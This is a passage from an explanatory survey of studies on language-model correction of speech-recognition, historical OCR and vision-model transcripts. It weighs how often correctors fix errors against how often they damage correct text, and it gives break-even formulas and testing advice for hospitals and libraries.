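The recordings came from three collections: 2,260 of Russian scientific sentences read by a speech synthesiser, 270 of Russian audiobooks, and 284 of English medical dictation. These counts exclude recordings for which at least one condition produced no output. The table gives the break-rate for each condition, followed in brackets by the improvement in WER in points.

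| Text to correct | Audio | Synthetic Russian | Russian audiobooks | English medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own draft | No | 31.9% (−2.78) | 16.3% (+0.38) | 12.8% (+0.88) |
| Own draft | Yes | 2.6% (+0.14) | 1.0% (+0.83) | 2.3% (+0.79) |
| Recogniser's output | No | 18.1% (+0.69) | 4.0% (+0.48) | 13.8% (−0.05) |
| Recogniser's output | Yes | 2.6% (+2.17) | 3.0% (+1.65) | 6.9% (+1.52) |

With the audio, the model introduced errors into at most one in 38 of its own correct drafts, compared with between an eighth and a third without it. It left "loss of hair" unchanged, whereas the text-only corrector had changed it to "loss of hearing". WER does not reflect this benefit for drafts of medical dictation, since it improved by 0.88 points without the audio and by 0.79 with it.

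The two correctors nearly tied because access to the audio reduced damage by 1.72 points but also reduced repair by 0.74 points and left 1.08 points more insertions in the text. For example, the text-only corrector changed "forxa" to the right drug name, while the corrector with audio left it alone. Many of the insertions are spelling differences. The reference transcripts write "postoperative" as one word, so "post operative" counts as having an extra word, and 77 of the 182 insertions in the drafts were halves of such compounds. The corrector with audio also wrote down more of the speakers' "uh"s, 14 compared with 6 in the drafts. These count as errors here, but a court reporter might want them.

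When the text came from a separate recogniser, giving the corrector the audio reduced damage and also increased repair on all three collections. In medical dictation, the share of words repaired rose from 2.06% to 3.31%. The recogniser had written "see you soon" where the speaker said "seizure", and only the corrector with audio fixed the error. Kudryavtsev and colleagues hypothesise that a model gets no new information from a recording it has already transcribed, whereas the same recording is new evidence about another system's output. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) reports a similar result for an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which consistently made its own medical transcripts worse but slightly improved those of Soniox, another strong recogniser.

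The damage also tended to affect specialist words. On the synthetic recordings, the drafts preserved 69.0% of annotated technical terms, compared with 66.1% after text-only correction and 69.3% after correction with the audio. Text-only correction roughly doubled the WER of the drafts but nearly quadrupled their CER, which suggests the model was replacing whole words with quite different ones, not just respelling them.

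It is uncertain how much of the difference is due to the audio, because the prompts differed too, partly because a model given only text has to be told that there is no audio. The text-only prompt for drafts also included an instruction to leave a fragment alone if unsure. That should have reduced damage, so it can't explain the higher break-rates. The extra repair of recogniser output is harder to attribute to the audio, because the text-only prompt there forbade adding or deleting words. Wording alone can have a large effect. In the control condition, the model transcribed the medical recordings a second time under a different prompt, with no text to correct, and the WER improved by 2.53 points, more than any of the correctors achieved there. The break-rates for audiobooks and medical dictation are based on few error-free transcripts, and they count changes of spelling as breaks.

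Without the audio, Voxtral-Small-24B, a model with downloadable weights, rarely edited its own drafts. Its fix-rate was between 1.5% and 3.8%, compared with 24.2% to 27.8% for Gemini. Giving Voxtral the audio increased repair in all six comparisons, while damage fell in three and rose in three. GPT Audio, tested only on recogniser output with the recording available, raised the WER by more than eight points on two of the three collections, with break-rates of 21.3% and 31.4%. Access to audio therefore does not by itself make a corrector safe. It restrained Gemini, which edited too much, but a team would have to test whether its own model responds the same way. A newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash may well edit with more restraint, but without the audio it would still have to guess what was said.

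### The break-even point

On the synthetic recordings, 79% of Gemini's drafts were entirely correct, or 790 of every 1,000, leaving 210 with at least one error. Without the audio, the corrector breaks 252 (31.9%) of the 790 correct drafts. Its fix-rates on the three collections imply that it improves between 51 and 58 of the 210 drafts with errors. It therefore breaks more than four drafts for each one it improves, and it would break more than it improved even if it improved all 210.

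The same sum works for any corrector. Let p be the share of transcripts that are already correct, b the break-rate and f the fix-rate. The corrector breaks a share p × b of all transcripts and improves a share (1 − p) × f, so it improves more than it breaks when

f > b × p / (1 − p)

The multiplier p / (1 − p) grows quickly as the recogniser gets more accurate. The last column below gives the break-rate at which a corrector with a fix-rate of 25%, close to Gemini's, introduces as many errors as it fixes.

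| Transcripts already correct | Multiplier | Break-even break-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 25% |
| 75% | 3 | 8.3% |
| 79% | 3.8 | 6.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.8% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.3% |

A team that installs a better recogniser can thus turn a useful corrector into a harmful one without changing the corrector at all.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, April 2026) derives the same condition for any step in which a language model revises an earlier answer. Its fix-rate is stricter because it counts an answer as corrected only if the answer becomes fully right. The Gemini drafts would probably have a lower fix-rate by that standard, since some of the 51 to 58 improved ones may still contain errors.

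In one of Reitich's experiments, two small models solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing each other's working. Llama 3.2 got 84% right on its own. After seeing Mistral's working, it corrected 32 wrong answers and lost 114 right ones. Mistral got only 35% right on its own, and after seeing Llama's working it corrected 263 answers and lost 10. Llama had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct, which explains part of the contrast, but it also lost a larger share of its right answers, 27% compared with Mistral's 6%. A break-rate therefore depends on the corrector, the task and the inputs, so a figure measured elsewhere is a poor substitute for a test on one's own transcripts.

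Total scores from before and after correction don't show how often a model fixes errors and how often it spoils correct output. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. The model may have spoiled 8 right answers and corrected none, or spoiled 17 and corrected all 9 wrong ones. Someone who buys a transcript corrector based on its effect on word error rate (WER) can't distinguish such cases either.

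### How much room there is to improve

According to the break-even condition, correction should help where the recogniser does badly. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* tests this on nine kinds of recording from HyPoradise, using one large language model, MiniMax-M3, to produce a corrected transcript from Whisper's five best candidates. It compares a plain prompt with one that includes a short file of rules. The same model writes the file by proposing changes based on its own scored mistakes, and a program keeps a change only if it improves the score on recordings set aside for this purpose. All figures below are WER in percent.

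| Recordings | Top candidate | Best candidate (oracle) | Plain prompt | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| TED talks | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Financial news | 4.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Air-travel queries | 7.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Noisy places | 9.9 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 9.4 |
| BBC programmes | 11.7 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
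| Accented English | 15.4 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| Interviews | 25.6 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 25.3 |

With the plain prompt, the corrector increased errors in all four kinds of recording with a starting WER below 5% and reduced them in all five with a higher WER. Above 5%, the gain did not keep growing with the WER. The interviews had by far the most errors but hardly improved, perhaps because even the best of Whisper's candidates was usually wrong. The paper reports a correlation of 0.90 between the starting WER and how much of the gap to the oracle the corrector with rules closed, but the figures in its table give about 0.18.

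The rules helped mainly by preventing edits. A typical rule is to keep the recogniser's word rather than normalise it. On financial news, 64% of the plain corrector's word edits broke a correct word, and the rules reduced this share to 35%. Some of the harm was trivial, such as changing a character's name from "Bessy" to "Bessie" or writing an amount in figures. In other cases the corrector deleted a word the speaker had said.

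The largest gains come from West Frisian, a language for which recognisers are still weak. It has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, gave GPT-5.1 the five best candidates from a Frisian recogniser. On a public test set, the WER fell from 13.5% to 8.9%, below the oracle's 9.6%. When they asked the model to choose a candidate instead of writing its own text, the WER fell only to 12.1%.

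GPT-5.1 might have seen the public sentences during training and recalled them instead of correcting them. To rule this out, Hao and colleagues recorded four speakers reading from a storybook with no electronic edition online and from sentences a native speaker wrote for the study. The WER on these recordings fell from 21.1% to 13.8%, again below the oracle (18.0%). The model improved 54.9% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse.

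On the public Frisian test set, Hao and colleagues counted 1,751 errors that GPT-5.1 corrected and 422 that it introduced, so about one edit in five was wrong. The recogniser had left so many errors that GPT-5.1 could still do much more good than harm without being unusually careful. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, raised the WER on the public set to 14.4% when it was only prompted. After training on Frisian, it left 97.3% of those sentences unchanged, which avoided most of the damage but also nearly all of the benefit.

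Correction does not always help, however, even when transcripts contain many errors. In *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested correction on transcripts of Chinese conversations with a character error rate (CER) of 27.9%. Qwen2.5-7B raised the CER to 36.4%, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B lowered it slightly, to 27.5%. In one transcript, the recogniser had written the title *The Ten Deadly Sins* correctly, but a corrector changed it to *The Missing*, which sounds similar in Chinese. Giving the correctors a store of names and terms from earlier in the conversation preserved the title, and it produced a lower CER than correction without the store in nine of ten comparisons. Even with the store, Qwen2.5-7B's CER was 31.8%, still higher than that of the uncorrected transcripts.

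Whether correction helps depends on the kind of errors in a transcript as well as the number. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*, Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 correct transcripts of speech by people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate. Correction cut WER from 31.1% to 24.3% for a recogniser trained on such speech, but the same prompt raised it from 34.7% to 41.0% for Whisper, which had not been trained on such speech and had more errors to begin with. The specially trained recogniser's errors tended to sound like what the person had said, which gives a corrector a clue to the intended words. Whisper's wrong words were less often close in sound and more often plausible in meaning. Across individual transcripts, though, similarity of sound predicted only a very small part of the benefit, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

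*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* reports the same contrast for drug names. Language models were good at correcting "fexifenadine" to "fexofenadine", an antihistamine, because the wrong form is not a word and has only one obvious correction. They struggled when one real drug name replaced another, as in mix-ups between metformin, a diabetes drug, and warfarin, which prevents blood clots.

### Checking before and after the edit

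A pipeline can also add checks before and after correction. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this in three stages, using the same language model throughout and only the speech recognizer's top transcript. First, the model looks for errors, and if it finds none, the transcript is left unchanged. If it finds an error, it locates the faulty word, considers its pronunciation, lists similar-sounding words and picks one. It repeats this until its confidence in the new sentence is higher than in the old one or it reaches a limit. Finally, the model checks its answer, and if the answer fails, the pipeline keeps the original transcript.

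Fang and colleagues added the parts one at a time to a corrector based on DeepSeek-V2, working on recordings of Mandarin with a starting CER of 5.06%:

- plain prompt: 53.10%
- with the search for errors: 8.19%
- with the steps for choosing a word: 7.05%
- with repetition: 4.89%
- with the final check: 4.69%

Most of the first figure comes from extra text, with insertions alone accounting for 38.76 points. With a plain prompt, language models sometimes refused to answer, added a phrase such as "This answer is", continued the story or repeated a word many times. Phukon and colleagues met the same problem when GPT-4 turned a two-word command into a line that included the words "corrected text". Such failures are easy to catch, and a program that compares the length of the input and the output would stop many of them.

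The final check is of this sort. It tests whether the answer has the required format and whether the model completed all the reasoning steps. It can reject a refusal or an unfinished answer, but it has no access to the recording, so a well-formed sentence about loss of hearing would pass. Of the 2,043 sentences in which the model had found a problem, the model was not confident in its new version of 128, and the final check rejected another 347. The pipeline changed the remaining 1,568. It turned a wrong sentence into a right one in 383 cases and a right sentence into a wrong one in 98. Most of the others were wrong both before and after, though Fang and colleagues say that the number of errors in sentences with several errors fell overall. The pipeline used more than three times as much input and output text as the plain prompt.

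Searching for errors first helps because a corrector can't damage a transcript it doesn't edit. Selective editing also helped outside speech, when *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) tested ways of repairing draft answers to financial questions. A general instruction to verify every answer recovered 8.1% of the requirements the drafts had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had met. A system that revised only the answers flagged by a first check, about 54% of them, recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. The damage among flagged answers was 5.3%, so part of the reduction in damage came from leaving the other answers unchanged.

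### When to switch a corrector on

To apply the break-even condition, a team needs a sample of its own recordings with correct transcripts. It runs the recogniser and the corrector on them, and counts how many transcripts were right at the start, how many of those the corrector broke, and how many of the rest it improved. It should then switch the corrector on only if

f > k × b × p / (1 − p)

Here k is the harm of breaking a correct transcript divided by the benefit of improving a faulty one. For a search index, k might be 1. In a hospital it should be higher, because a nurse may stop and ask about "forxa" but will not question a wrong dose that looks familiar. With k = 5 and 79% of transcripts already correct, a corrector that broke only 2.6% of the correct ones would have to improve more than 49% of the faulty ones to do more good than harm.

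The sample has to be large enough to reveal rare breaks. When 95% of transcripts are already correct, a corrector with a fix-rate of 25% has to keep its break-rate below about 1.3%, even with k = 1. If it breaks none of 230 randomly chosen correct transcripts, the team can be about 95% confident that it meets that limit, but finding no breaks in only 20 would prove very little.

The calculation is best done separately for each kind of recording. When Reitich predicted results for a changed mix of easy and hard arithmetic problems, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1 points with a single pair of rates and 3.8 points with separate rates for each level of difficulty. A hospital might find that correction helps with dictation from a noisy ward but does harm in a quiet office. It should also count changes to doses, drug names and negations separately, since these may not show up in an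 overall figure.

If the pipeline can supply the audio, the team should test the corrector with it, preferably on the output of a separate recogniser. A corrector that fails on whole transcripts may still pass if its task is narrower. For example, the team can forbid it to change numbers or let it edit only words with low confidence scores. If the speaker is still on the line, the system can ask them to repeat the doubtful word.

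## Correcting old OCR text without the page image

In a speech pipeline, the corrector can often use the recording as well, but a library correcting old OCR text usually has to work without the page image. Libraries hold millions of newspaper and book pages that OCR programs turned into text years or decades ago, often with many errors. The scans may still exist, but few institutions can afford to process them all again. They can instead give a language model the faulty text, perhaps with the date and the title of the newspaper, and ask it to restore the original wording.

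*OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the eighteenth century. The OCR text had "pi&ure" for "picture" and "gneralfcope" for "general scope", where the program had misread the old long s as an f. Llama, a language model from Meta, corrected both. It also changed "it's" to "its" in phrases such as "half it's value". Writers of the time often used an apostrophe there, so the book very probably had "it's", in which case the model introduced an error.

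### The HIPE-OCRepair competition

In *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents*, Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can remove old OCR errors without adding new ones. They write that a model that silently modernises words is "not improving a transcript but altering the source". Four teams corrected text from newspapers and books in English, French and German from the seventeenth to the twentieth century. The test data contained 740 units, each a page, a paragraph or a longer stretch of newspaper text. Fonseca Cacho (2026) points out in *Rewrite, Then Veto* that the official scoring program leaves out 150 of the German pages, so the results rest on 590 units. The organisers had also removed documents with a character error rate (CER) above 15%, so the competition did not cover the worst pages.

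The main score is the character match error rate (cMER):

cMER = (S + D + I) / (H + S + D + I)

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters, and H is the number that match the correct text. Unlike CER, cMER can't exceed 100%. If a model copies a line of 50 characters perfectly and then adds 100 more, the CER is 200% and the cMER is 67%. The organisers add up these counts over a whole test set before dividing, so long units count for more than short ones.

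An average like this can improve while many documents get worse, so the competition also has a preference score:

preference = (units improved − units made worse) / all units

A score of 0.90 could mean that a system improved 95% of the units and harmed 5%, or that it improved 90% and left the rest unchanged.

| System | Method | cMER | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnF-Mistral, run 1 | Further training on old texts, fine-tuning, checks | 0.0050 | 0.90 |
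| BnF-Mistral, run 3 | Same method, other training settings | 0.0071 | 0.87 |
| BnF-Mistral, run 2 | Same method, other training settings | 0.0090 | 0.87 |
| BLOCR | Prompt only (DeepSeek and Gemma 3) | 0.0106 | 0.70 |
| L3i | Fine-tuning (Qwen3-14B) | 0.0176 | 0.36 |
| No correction | | 0.0226 | 0 |

The winning run reduced errors from about one character in 44 to one in 200. The fourth team, Zakaria-ENSIAS, skipped one of the eight test sets, so it has no overall rank.

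### Nearly clean pages

Three of the test sets come from the same collection of German books, printed in old Fraktur type. The organisers ran OCR on the original scans and on two artificially degraded versions, using different pages for each level of noise. This lets readers compare the systems on similar text with few, some or many errors. The table gives cMER in percent, from the scores HIPE-OCRepair published for each run.

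| System | Nearly clean | Some noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 2.40 | 5.46 |
| BnF-Mistral, run 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| BnF-Mistral, run 2 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.75 |
| BnF-Mistral, run 3 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| BLOCR | 0.76 | 1.77 | 3.38 |
| L3i | 0.58 | 2.23 | 4.71 |
| Zakaria-ENSIAS | 1.14 | 2.50 | not submitted |

Every run reduced the error on the noisiest pages, and the best removed 85% of it. On the nearly clean pages, five of the six runs increased the error, including the run that won the competition. Only BnF-Mistral's run 2 lowered it, from 0.40% to 0.29%. The nearly clean set had only 30 pages, and the 95% interval for the winning run's error (0.29% to 0.93%) includes the original 0.40%. The winning run may therefore not have done harm, but BLOCR and Zakaria-ENSIAS clearly did.

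A corrector is risky on nearly clean pages for the same reason it is risky after a good speech recogniser. Such a page has about 8 errors in 2,000 characters, so a model that fixed all 8 would gain nothing if it also spoiled one in 250 of the correct characters. The noisiest pages have about 109 errors, and a model that fixed them all could spoil about one correct character in 17 before it stopped improving the text.

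The overall ranking barely reflects this because it weights the three languages equally, which leaves the nearly clean pages with one eighteenth of the total weight. Such pages would matter far more in a library where most of the text is already good.

### A run that helped most units and still added errors

In French, the Zakaria-ENSIAS run had a preference score of 0.595, so it must have improved at least 59.5% of the units. Yet its average error was 1.85%, higher than the 1.76% with no correction. On long newspaper passages it did well by both measures, cutting the error from 1.84% to 1.37%. On short newspaper paragraphs the preference score was still positive, at 0.36, but the error rose from 1.69% to 2.33%.

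The two scores can conflict because the preference score counts every unit once, however large the change. Suppose ten paragraphs of 1,000 characters have 17 errors each. A corrector fixes 8 errors in each of eight paragraphs, leaves the ninth alone and deletes 100 characters from the tenth. Its preference score is 0.7, but total errors rise from 170 to about 206.

Something like this probably happened with the French paragraphs. The error rose even when every paragraph counted equally, so the greater weight of long units doesn't explain it. The team's safeguard against bad outputs accepted anything between 0.35 and 2.8 times the length of the input, so a response that left out half a paragraph would have passed. The team also instructed the model to remove garbled fragments, which may have encouraged it to delete text it should have repaired. Ehrmann and colleagues don't report which outputs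 caused the rise.

The run's many small repairs might outweigh the damage to a few paragraphs if the text is used for a search engine, but not for a historian who needs one of those paragraphs. The historian would also have no sign that anything was missing.

### What the winning team did

BnF-Mistral was a joint team from the National Library of France and the AI company Mistral. It started from Mistral Small 3, a model with 24 billion parameters, and adapted it in several steps:

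1. The team continued the model's general training on about 80 billion tokens (word fragments) from the library's documents from before 1900, along with other multilingual text. This gave the model a prior closer to the language of the period.
2. It fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 samples from the competition's data, and added artificial pairs of faulty and correct text. To make these, it damaged clean periodicals with the kinds of character confusion found in the competition data, then kept only the hard examples.
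3. A judging step flagged corrections that seemed to contain invented text, missing text or too many changes. The model then tried again, up to three times. This reduced the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%.
4. If a corrected document differed from the OCR text by more than 15% of its characters, the system sent it to a larger model.

The fall from 42% to 6% is impressive, but it only measures how often the judge objected. Because no step had access to the page image, the retries may have produced better corrections or merely ones that the judge could not fault. Firmer evidence comes from validation data, on which the team reports that the full set of checks after fine-tuning improved the cMER by 27%. If the checks helped as much in the test, the fine-tuned model would have scored about 0.007 without them, still ahead of BLOCR, so most of the winning margin seems to come from the training.

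However, L3i's fine-tuned model finished behind BLOCR, which used only prompts. L3i reduced the error by 42% to 48% on short newspaper paragraphs but did not reduce it on the longer English and French passages. This may be because it split texts into separate chunks of 256 tokens. Kanerva and colleagues found that correction worked notably worse on chunks of 50 to 100 words than on chunks of 200 to 300, and that it was least effective just after a cut. With Llama-3.1-70B, the CER fell by 29.1% in the last ten words before a cut but by only 9.8% in the first ten after it. Showing the model the preceding chunk increased the reduction after the cut to about 21%.

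### Studies that found little or no benefit

In a paper subtitled "No Free Lunches", Kanerva and colleagues prompted seven models, without fine-tuning, to correct 200 passages of eighteenth-century English and 200 from Finnish newspapers of 1836 to 1918. In English, GPT-4o reduced the character error rate by 58.1% and Llama-3.1-70B by 38.7%, but Mixtral raised it by 14.9%. In Finnish, GPT-4o reduced it by 11.9%, and the six models with downloadable weights, none of which officially supported Finnish, made the text worse by 19% to 77%.

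Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources*, report even worse results. They converted 14 Spanish publications about the Visigothic kingdom into text with several programs, then had Qwen3-8B correct the output of five of the programs, paragraph by paragraph. The corrections made all five outputs worse. Output from the best program, Marker, went from 98.70% of characters correct to 82.82%. The model replaced a scholar's correct Latin "possessores" with the Spanish "poseedores", even though it was prompted to keep the original content unchanged.

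Changes like translating the Latin in a Spanish text can't account for most of the loss. On clean scans, Marker's accuracy fell from 99.56% to 51.66%, so the model must have added or left out a great deal. Gómez Rey and colleagues mention that it sometimes wrote explanations instead of returning the corrected text, and they describe no step for removing them. Such a step can reverse a result. Kanerva and colleagues aligned each response with the OCR text and cut whatever came before or after the matching part. Without this, Llama-3.1-70B would have raised the English CER by 53.6%.

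### Why the results disagree

The amount of noise explains part of the disagreement, as the German books show, but there is no fixed level above which correction helps. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (Konstantinidis, Zahiragic et al., 2026) tested ten language models on correcting 94 snippets of Swiss newspapers, each read by five OCR programs. The older GPT-4o and the fairly small Qwen3 32B raised the CER on the two cleanest OCR outputs (2.90% and 3.66%) and lowered it on the other three. The other eight models, most of them newer, lowered it on all five. Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it most, by an average of 44.5%. So better models can safely correct cleaner text, though even the cleanest output here had about seven times the error rate of the nearly clean German pages.

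The type of noise also matters. One of the Spanish pipelines started with 11% of its characters wrong, which should have left plenty to fix, but it still lost ten points of accuracy. Some OCR programs had mixed up the columns of a page or missed text, and a model that sees one paragraph at a time can't fix those errors.

Another part of the explanation is how well the model knows the language and period. Fonseca Cacho fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B on 1,572 examples from the competition's training data, and its cMER on the test fell from 0.0148 to 0.0096. A model that doesn't know old text well tends to make it more modern. In *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026), a corrector changed the old German spelling "frey" to "frei" and inserted "Zeit für mich" ("time for me") into a sentence about a death bell. The same corrector made 168 repairs and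 only 14 degradations on one test set, so it would be useful for search, but its spelling changes would make it unsuitable for an edition that has to preserve the original spelling.

Finally, the studies count different things as errors. The competition's scorer lowercases all text and replaces punctuation with spaces, because search engines often do the same. It therefore doesn't penalise a corrector for changing "1,250" to "1.250", although a reader might take the second for a much smaller number. It does penalise changes to accents and to old spellings such as "frey". Gómez Rey and colleagues used a stricter measure that also penalises changes to punctuation.

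Kanerva and colleagues show how much such choices can matter. They treated the long s as an ordinary s and, in Finnish, the old w as a v. Had they counted these as differences, GPT-4o's gain in English would have shrunk from 58.1% to 34.9%, and its 11.9% gain in Finnish would have become a 10.1% loss. The output is the same in both cases, so whether the model helped depends on whether the library wants the old letters preserved. The HIPE-OCRepair paper likewise attributes the contradictory findings of earlier studies partly to differences in data, scoring and the quality of the reference text.

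### Deciding what to do with a collection

Before correcting text in bulk, a library should randomly sample pages from each part of the collection that is likely to differ, for example by decade, typeface or OCR program. It then has to transcribe those pages from the scans to measure the noise. Thirty pages were too few to establish whether the winning run harmed nearly clean text, and detecting a difference that small would probably have taken a few hundred. The scoring should suit the use, so if scholars will quote the text, errors in capitals, punctuation and old letters have to count.

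The next step is to run the candidate models on the sample and compare each one's output with the uncorrected text, separately for each part. On the nearly clean German pages, leaving the text alone beat five of the six runs. An average over the whole collection can hide this harm to clean pages. BLOCR added 0.36 points of error to the nearly clean pages and removed 0.63 points from those with some noise. If a library had only these two kinds of page, all about equally long, correcting everything would add errors overall once more than 64% of the pages were nearly clean, while correcting only the noisier pages would reduce errors whatever the mix.

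If a model passes, the library should still limit what it can change, most simply by checking the length of its output. The competition's newspaper paragraphs had 9 to 15 lines, so rejecting any output more than 10% shorter than its input would catch the loss of two lines, though it would not catch "poseedores".

Fonseca Cacho's method checks a language model's edits individually. The model rewrites the whole text, a program aligns the rewrite with the OCR text and separates the differences into blocks, and a small second model estimates how likely each block is to be an improvement. If the estimate is below about 0.5, the program restores the original characters. On the nearly clean German pages, four models without fine-tuning had raised the error from 0.40% to between 0.88% and 1.48%, and restoring the rejected blocks reduced it to between 0.33% and 0.40%.

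Letting the model edit freely and then reversing some of the edits worked better than telling it where to edit. When Fonseca Cacho gave Qwen3-8B the true location of every error and asked it for replacements, the cMER roughly doubled, from 0.0275 to 0.0562. The model often repeated the faulty text and then copied some of the words that followed it.

However, the veto raised the cMER of the competition's winning run from 0.0050 to 0.0065, because most of that run's edits were right, including most of the ones the veto reversed. It also worsened the results of four of five models on the French newspaper passages, for which there had been no development data. A library should therefore set the threshold using its own sample. The second model also learned from the competition's scorer and never trained on edits that change only capitals or punctuation, so it can't be relied on to stop them.

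Whatever the library decides, it should keep the raw OCR text next to the corrected version. The search index can then include both, and anyone who doubts a passage can compare them. A better model in the future will also need the raw text to start from. If "poseedores" has replaced "possessores" in the only copy, a later corrector will leave it unchanged because it is a valid Spanish word.

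## Document readers that correct while they read

A library that corrects old OCR text can compare the corrected version with the raw one. A vision-language model (VLM) that transcribes a page directly produces no raw version, because it recognizes and corrects the text in a single step. If the page says "denturist" and the transcript says "dentist", no text file in the pipeline contains the word "denturist", so the change can be found only by checking the transcript against the image.

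An auditor can check the whole transcript against the page, but this is slow. The auditor can also have a different program transcribe the same page, then check the image wherever the two transcripts differ. The second method is much quicker, but it misses any error that both programs make.

### Nine tools and a 317-page report

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* (2026) used the second approach. The Consortium works on formats such as braille and talking books for people who cannot read ordinary print. Producers of these formats often have to start from a PDF. The test document was the 317-page final report of a Canadian public inquiry into the shootings that began in Portapique, Nova Scotia, in April 2020.

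The PDF had a text layer, the stored text that a screen reader speaks aloud, and the testers exported it as their reference. They left out tables, matched paragraphs of at least 100 characters to the same paragraphs in the transcript, and compared each pair word by word. For Gemini Flash 3.5, a general-purpose VLM from Google, they matched 1,404 paragraphs containing about 70,000 words, and 3.34% of the words differed.

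Most of the differences were faults in the reference. The text layer had kept about 478 end-of-line hyphens, as in "estab-lished", lowercased a capital V, I or X about 175 times, as in "COvID-19", and run words together in a few places. Gemini had read all of these correctly from the page. The listed faults add up to about 660, well short of the 2,300 or so differing words that 3.34% implies, and the DAISY Consortium does not itemise the rest. A blind reader who opens this PDF hears the faulty version, so the VLM's transcript would be a clear improvement for them.

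The testers checked the remaining differences against the page and found that four were Gemini's own changes. It had corrected two of the report's mistakes ("theme" to "them" and "came" to "come"), respelled a name in Mi'kmaq, and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac".

The testers then ran the report through other tools. They count nine, but these seem to be eight programs, with Gemini counted twice because it was run with two prompts. To find changes, they compared each transcript with the output of the programs without a language model and checked the differences by eye.

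| Tool | What it reads | Runs | Changes and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobat Pro, MuPDF | Text layer | 1 each | All the faults of the text layer |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Image, without a language model | 1 per language setting | 7, or 1 with French switched on |
| Gemini, first prompt | Image | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini, verbatim prompt | Image | 5 | 0–2 per run |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Image | 5 | 8–12 per run |
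| Marker | Image | 7 | The same 7 in every run, plus misread letters in some |
| Mistral OCR | Image | 5 | "Portapique" to "Portuguese" 3–5 times per run, and a few others |
| Equalify Reflow | PDF structure, then image | 5 | About 260 changed quotation marks, one corrected typo and 0–3 paraphrases per run |

Marker made seven changes, including "denturist" (someone who makes and fits dentures) to "dentist" and the first name "Michaella" to "Michaela". The seven changes appeared in all three of its price tiers. In all five runs, Mistral OCR wrote "Portuguese" instead of the name of the village where the shootings began. PaddleOCR-VL made visible errors, such as ":30" for "11:30", but it also changed "disserved" to "dissolved", which a reader would probably not question.

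Reflow, which has a language model edit a first transcript against the page image, behaved differently on each run. One run changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2". Another had a witness "hearing about the shootings" where the report has "reading". Running Reflow twice and comparing the outputs would have revealed most of these paraphrases, but the same check would have missed all seven of Marker's changes because Marker repeated them exactly.

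Comparing the outputs of different language-model tools has a similar weakness. Gemini, Marker, Mistral OCR and Reflow all changed "theme" to "them", so their agreement on a word is poor evidence that the word is on the page.

ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program, did not change the wording. Set to English only, it got seven accented or foreign characters wrong. After the testers added French, its only error was "Utoya" for "Utøya". By this count, it was the most faithful reader of the page images. But the pages were clean and printed, and the test left out tables and short lines, where many of the figures in reports appear.

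### What a verbatim prompt achieves

The first prompt given to Gemini had detailed instructions on footnotes and headings but none to copy the text exactly. The DAISY Consortium added a rule to copy the text character for character, leave even obvious mistakes alone, and never respell a name. The rule allowed a few exceptions, such as rejoining words split at the end of a line.

With this prompt, one of five runs made no changes and the others made one or two each. The surname stayed correct in all five. Two runs corrected "came", a third changed "provided" to "provide", and a fourth changed the Mi'kmaq name "We'kopekwitk" to "We'rekopekwitk". That extra syllable contradicts the Consortium's conclusion that no run altered a name or a place. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the first prompt was run only once.

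In a controlled test, a prompt that forbade corrections reduced a model's errors on scrambled text but increased them on clean text. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) took web text, scrambled the letters inside some of the words ("standard" might become "sdanartd") and turned it into page images. Scrambling raised the word error rate (WER) of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM, by 2.04 percentage points, but by only 1.07 points when the prompt warned of odd words and forbade corrections. On pages with no scrambled words, the same prompt raised the WER from 0.29% to 0.66%.

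By these figures, the prompt removes 0.60 points of error from a scrambled page and adds 0.37 to a normal one. If all pages are equally long, the prompt reduces total error only when more than 38% of them contain as much odd text as the scrambled ones. For a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, the threshold is about 20%. An archive may still prefer the prompt if it adds visible misspellings and removes silent repairs, but the archive would have to check its own output to find out whether this is the case.

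### Pages of improbable text

A model that reads the letters on an ordinary page and one that predicts the words from its prior usually produce the same transcript. To distinguish them, a perturbation test alters a text to make it improbable, renders it as an image, and uses the altered text as the correct answer. A model that reads the letters will reproduce the odd text, while one that predicts the words will tend to write something more likely.

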